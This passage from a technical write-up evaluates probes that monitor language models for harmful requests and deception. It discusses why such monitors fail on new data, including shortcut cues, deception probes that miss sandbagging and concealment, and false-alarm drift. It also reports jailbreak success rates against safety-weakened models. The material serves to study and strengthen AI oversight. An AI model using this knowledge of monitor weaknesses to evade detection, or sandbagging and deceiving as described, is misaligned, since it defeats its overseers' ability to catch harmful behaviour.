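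In the three-feature example, the runs share few features, but their subspaces overlap heavily and their predictions are close. It is then reasonable to publish the monitor and describe the subspace, but not to name individual features as the distinctions the model makes. If the features match but the predictions differ, the cause is probably the probe's weights or threshold, and a stronger penalty or more calibration data may be enough to fix it. If the features and subspaces both differ but the predictions agree, the activations may contain several copies of the same information. One can check this by erasing one run's subspace and refitting.

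## Testing the representation on new data and checking whether the model uses it

Even a representation found in every run may rely on an accidental cue, and it can then fail on new prompts. Detecting this takes new data. A representation can also predict well on all data even if the model doesn't use it to produce the behaviour. Checking whether the model uses it takes experiments that change the activations.

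### How a cue passes as sufficient

Suppose every harmful request in the training data is a command and every harmless one is a question, but in the test data harmful and harmless requests each come in both forms.

| Request | Share of training data | Share of test data | Chance of an unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.10 |
| Harmless command | 0 | 1/4 | 0.10 |
| Harmful question | 0 | 1/4 | 0.90 |
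| Harmful command | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.90 |

One representation records only whether the request is harmful, and another only whether it is a command. In the training data, the harmful requests are exactly the commands, so both representations divide the data into the same two cells. Each is therefore a coarsest exactly sufficient representation, and the uniqueness result can't distinguish them.

| What the representation records | Training log loss | Test, same forecasts | Test, refitted forecasts |
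|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Command or question | 0.325 | 1.204 | 0.693 |
| Both | 0.325 | Undefined for new combinations | 0.325 |

Even after refitting, a predictor that uses the representation with only the form can't do better than 0.693 nats, which is the loss from guessing 50% every time. Refitting can restore good predictions from the finer representation, which kept both the form and the harmfulness, but a method looking for the coarsest representation would have dropped one of the two.

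The cue doesn't have to match the property perfectly. If the two differed in one training prompt in a thousand, the form alone would have an excess loss of 0.0018 nats, which is still within a tolerance of 0.002.

### Harmfulness probes on unseen datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones. The safe prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from one of two collections. On held-out prompts from the same sources, accuracy was at least 98.8%. On HarmBench and AdvBench, where every prompt is harmful, the same probes detected between 0% and 43%. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another set of everyday requests, so their main error was classifying unfamiliar prompts as safe. These figures depend on a fixed threshold, and the probes may have been better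 at ranking prompts by harmfulness than at classifying them.

To find the cues, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. They correctly classified 83% to 100% of a subset that GPT-4o had also rephrased. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process. The training data had few harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, much like the training column of the table above.

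More varied training data helps but doesn't solve the problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and held out one dataset at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on the held-out datasets. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models. SAE features did worse than raw activations, with a held-out AUROC of 0.838.

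Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises the source often gets the label right. A classifier trained to name the source from SAE features was correct 96.6% of the time. To look for features that depend on particular sources, Fomin compared each feature's weight w_j in the full probe with its weight after leaving out dataset i:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

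A value near 1 means the weight is stable, and a low or negative value marks a possible shortcut. This measure flagged 28% to 44% of the top features as possible shortcuts. A weight can also fall because a correlated feature takes over part of it, so a low value doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the earlier study found that these shortcuts did not causally account for the drop. Deleting the flagged features is therefore not a reliable fix.

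A probe can rank responses well and still give many more false alarms than its threshold was chosen to allow. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with text classifiers on held-out responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.996 for the best text classifier. But at a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms on calibration data, that probe gave 19.0% false alarms on the test data. The other three probes gave 10.4% to 14.5%, while the two text classifiers stayed close to the target at 5.6% and 6.2%.

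At the 3.66% rate of harmful answers used earlier, about 16% of the alarms from a probe that catches 98.6% of harmful answers would be correct, compared with 43% at the intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Deception probes on unseen kinds of deception

Changing only the topic is a weak test. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0. But all the lies used the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

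Transfer between kinds of deception is much worse. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* used three datasets: false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play, and statements that contradict the model's beliefs. The AUROC was at least 0.98 when a probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, but ranged from 0.147 to 0.874 over four sizes of Gemma 3 when the probe was tested on a different one.

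The lowest value came from applying the largest model's factual-question probe to contradicted beliefs. In this case, the probe usually ranks honest answers above deceptive ones, so its score contains information about the new label, but in reverse.

In the same paper, the model may have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the factual-question probe's "deceptive" examples, despite an instruction to lie. The probe scored these examples as highly as the successful lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both groups in the two models tested. It therefore seems to detect the instruction to deceive, or a state that the instruction causes, rather than whether the answer is deceptive.

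*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) trained probes on true and false statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on ten richer datasets. A probe trained with the usual instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the single probe that did best on validation data had 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, which is probably too high because a probe can come out best partly by chance.

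A probe's weights can't be used directly on another model, because the coordinates of the two models' activations have different meanings. But some findings about how to train probes recur across models. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, and 71.0% in a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B.

Activations can contain the information even when a probe transfers poorly. Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on the target data scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that performance may come from cues specific to each dataset, so these scores are an optimistic estimate of what a general deception detector could achieve.

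### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train on data in which the cue is sometimes wrong. If one training prompt in ten were a harmless command or a harmful question, a representation that recorded only the form would lose 0.146 nats, more than any sensible tolerance would allow. This requires collecting and labelling such prompts, and knowing or guessing which cues need counterexamples.

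In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, the factual-question probe for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to a mean AUROC of 0.485 when the model answered in styles such as slang or sarcasm. A new probe trained on four styles averaged 0.983 on four others. The paper attributes the improvement to the varied training, but the new probe also read a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained without the extra styles reached 0.921 on the same four test styles. The extra training data therefore account for only the last 0.062 of the improvement, and the rest probably came from the change of layer.

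A stricter remedy is to require sufficiency on every dataset e with a single shared rule c:

loss_e(c(T)) − R_e(A) ≤ ε for every e

The datasets must share one forecasting rule. Suppose a second training dataset reverses the pattern, so that all its harmful requests are questions and all its harmless ones are commands. The form of the request is then exactly sufficient on each dataset separately, but the two datasets require opposite forecasts. If they are equally common, the best shared forecast is 0.50 for both forms, with an excess loss of 0.368 nats on each dataset. A shared rule also makes single-class datasets useful. Without it, a dataset in which every prompt is harmful could not rule out any representation, because even a constant would be sufficient.

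This requires enough test cases from every dataset. By the 8/ε rule, detecting an excess of 0.01 nats on each of 18 datasets takes about 14,400 held-out cases in total. The coarsest representation that passes everywhere may also need more cells. Sometimes no representation can pass everywhere, because the same activation pattern carries different risks in different settings. For example, the pattern in the section on labels was riskier in coding tasks than in chat. We then have to include the setting as an input to the rule or accept a larger loss. A representation that passes on every available dataset may still fail on a new one.

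The third remedy is to run the monitor on the coarse representation but store a finer one in reserve. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* shows why this can help. A Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). But probes trained on labels from the new datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations.

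The components that transferred were not the ones with the largest weights in the role-play probe. Selecting components with labels from the new dataset let a probe trained only on role-play reach an AUROC of 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging with 13 or 14 components. A language model that chose components from their descriptions, without seeing the new data, also improved on the original probe, reaching 0.881 and 0.662. Compressing the representation to match the original probe's score would have ruled out both improvements.

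Storing 100 components at two bytes each takes 200 bytes per response. Labelling new data is a larger burden. Even with 1,000 new labelled cases, a logistic probe on 100 components has an expected excess loss of about 0.05 nats from estimation alone. The reserve can also omit information needed to predict a later label. In Fomin's experiments, the best token to read depended on the dataset. Accuracy on HarmBench was 65% at the last token before the answer and 43% at the last token of the user's message, while on another dataset it was 29% and 71%, respectively. It would therefore be safer to keep both positions in the reserve.

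David and Fomin instead read the probe at the end of an added instruction that asks the model to classify the request. They then discard the instruction so that it doesn't affect the answer. On held-out datasets, this raised the mean AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. The instruction adds 29 tokens of processing per request. Because the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", David and Fomin don't claim that the probe measures harmfulness itself.

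### Prediction, steering and removal

Good transfer still leaves open whether the model uses the representation. Three tests are easy to confuse:

| Test | Procedure | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Read w·h from activation h | The activations contain information about the label |
| Steering | Replace h with h + αv | A push along v can change the behaviour |
| Removal | Replace h with h − (w·h)w | The behaviour depended on the component along w |

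Suppose a model encodes harmfulness in two coordinates, but only the first affects whether later layers produce a refusal. Both coordinates predict refusal equally well, but removing the first stops the refusals, while removing the second has no effect.

Successful steering along a direction v also doesn't show that the model normally relies on v. If the model uses a direction u, a push of strength α along v moves the activation along u by α(u·v). If v has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to u, a push along v therefore moves the activation as far along u as a direct push would, provided it is five times as strong. Successful steering shows only that v overlaps with something the model uses, or that a large push disrupts the model.

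The problem also affects trained bottlenecks. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues created artificial data in which two known factors determined the behaviour. A bottleneck trained to reconstruct the input and predict the behaviour retained all the information about both factors (a score of 1.0), but scored only between 0 and 0.21 for keeping them in separate coordinates. Mixing two factors loses no information, so we can't identify which coordinates correspond to the causes from good prediction alone.

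Goyal and colleagues define a cause by swapping one coordinate between two inputs with different behaviours. The coordinate is sufficient if the swap produces the other input's behaviour in some cases, and necessary if swapping any other single coordinate never does. Training a bottleneck to meet these conditions raised the separation score to between 0.90 and 1.0. The method assumes that changing one factor is enough to move between certain groups of behaviours. The artificial data was built to satisfy that assumption, but nobody can verify it for refusal in a real model.

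### A removal check for safety probes

A 2026 proposal for linear safety probes makes removal a required test. The experiments found directions for refusal and sycophancy in two ways, from the difference between class means and from a logistic probe, and then projected each direction out of the activations at every token. The main results were:

| Behaviour | After removing the mean difference | After removing the probe's direction |
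|---|---|---|
| Refusal in Llama 3 | Falls | Falls |
| Refusal in Gemma 2 | Rises by 3 points | Falls |
| Sycophancy in Llama 3 | Falls | No clear change |
| Refusal in Mistral 7B | Doesn't fall | Doesn't fall at three of four checkpoints |

The mean difference in Mistral predicted refusal no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. The other directions reportedly predicted the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering along them also worked. Neither way of finding a direction was consistently better at removal.

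The proposed explanation is that the difference between class means can combine the signal the model uses with an accidental one, such as formality. Suppose unsafe prompts are on average 1 unit higher on the signal s and 3 units higher on the cue f. Removing the mean difference replaces s with

s′ = 0.9s − 0.3f

On a prompt without the cue, 90% of the signal remains. But on prompts like those used to find the direction, the average difference in s′ between the classes is zero, so this explanation works best on prompts where the cue or the signal is present without the other. Behaviour that persists on the original kind of prompt needs another explanation, such as a second copy of the signal.

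To reduce the influence of such cues, the proposed method recomputes the mean difference after removing the direction of greatest variation within the classes. It keeps the old direction if its cosine similarity with the new one is at least 0.80, and otherwise uses the new one. It then removes the chosen direction and raises an alarm unless the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour is entirely on the expected side of zero. For Gemma 2, removing the old direction raised refusals by 3 points, while removing the new one lowered them by 17 points.

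The check found a working direction in 17 of 22 combinations of model, behaviour and checkpoint, and raised an alarm in the other 5. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the 0.80 threshold was set using the same 22 cases, which cover only two behaviours. The test also needs enough prompts to distinguish a real change from noise. With 200 prompts in each condition and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error of the change is 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 17-point fall but not a 3-point rise.

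The main objection to removal tests is that other parts of the model may compensate. Later layers can rebuild the signal from another copy, or the model may refuse when either of two signals is present, so removing one at a time changes nothing even though the model uses both. If removing a direction doesn't change the behaviour, this therefore shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on that direction alone at that layer. Removing several candidates together, or repeating the removal at later layers, can uncover some of this compensation.

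Removing a direction can also disrupt the behaviour for unrelated reasons, by damaging the activations. Removing random directions of similar size and checking performance on ordinary tasks would help rule this out. Even with these checks, the result wouldn't show that the direction represents harmfulness. If the model refuses requests because of alarming words, removing the direction for those words will reduce refusals.

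The check also works for other representations, with some changes. For a set of directions, we project out the whole subspace, and for SAE features, we subtract each feature's contribution to the activation. A partition into cells has no direction to remove, so the natural test is to swap activations between prompts in different cells and see whether the model's behaviour on each prompt changes to match the cell its new activation came from.

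### Concentrating harmfulness in a linear subspace

Information about harmfulness would be easier to remove if training confined it to a few directions. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose training a model to name the unsafe concepts in a request before it answers, which they argue concentrates information about harmfulness in a linear subspace.

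The proof concerns a simplified model with two outputs, one that predicts whether the request is harmful and one that decides whether to refuse. Both are logistic functions of a transformed activation h̃. At any stationary point of training, where small changes no longer affect the loss to first order, the result is

Cov(h̃, Z) = (α + γ)w

where Z is the harmfulness label, w is the weight vector of the harmfulness output, γ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and α is a constant. Yang and colleagues conclude that the information about Z becomes concentrated along w as γ approaches zero.

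The equation supports a weaker conclusion, that the difference between the class means, which is proportional to the covariance, lines up with the classifier's weights. It doesn't cover nonlinear information, which can remain even when the covariance is zero, as in the earlier example of an output that is unsafe when exactly one of two features is on. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their practice differs from the proof, because they fine-tune an ordinary language model without two separate outputs.

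The paper's argument that concentration is necessary also relies on an overly broad claim, that any non-constant transformation that makes activations independent of harmfulness distorts them more than replacing every activation with the average. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for topic. Replacing only the harmfulness coordinate with its average removes harmfulness completely, preserves the topic, and causes less distortion than replacing both. Removing harmfulness has to damage other useful information only when that information is related to harmfulness.

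The practical results are better than the theory. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak fell from 44.9% to 10.4% with one method of editing activations and from 44.3% to 22.4% with another. Average performance on mathematics and coding hardly changed. Using the same generic concept for every unsafe training prompt raised the success rates by 3.5 to 36 percentage points, depending on the attack. But the training also teaches the model to reason about danger and refuse, so the lower success rates may not be due to linear concentration. Because the model was retrained, the results also don't show that harmfulness was concentrated in the original model.

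### When prediction is enough

When a monitor's output triggers an action outside the model, such as blocking an answer or sending it to a reviewer, the monitor only has to predict reliably. It doesn't need causal evidence that the model uses the representation, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though it plays no part in the fire.

Guan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model after further training on harmless data had weakened its safeguards. Two kinds of jailbreak succeeded 50.0% of the time on average. The team then passed the model's finished answers through a 32-billion-parameter model and blocked those that a probe on the larger model flagged. This reduced the success rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The probe was useful even though the activations it read can't have influenced the answers, which the smaller model had already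 written.

The reply holds only if the monitor is reliable. It has to work on the prompts it will receive, at the threshold it will use, and operators have to keep checking labelled samples as those prompts change. The 19% false alarm rate occurred even though the ranking was excellent. Causal evidence can give some reason to expect a probe to keep working, but it can't replace these checks, because the model may rely on an accidental cue.

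Editing the activations or explaining how the model decides requires evidence that the model uses the representation, as well as evidence that the representation predicts the property. Removing a direction that the model doesn't use leaves the behaviour in place while the monitor's readings look safe. Similarly, a two-cell summary that predicts refusal perfectly could record a by-product of the decision rather than part of its cause, and only an intervention can distinguish these cases.
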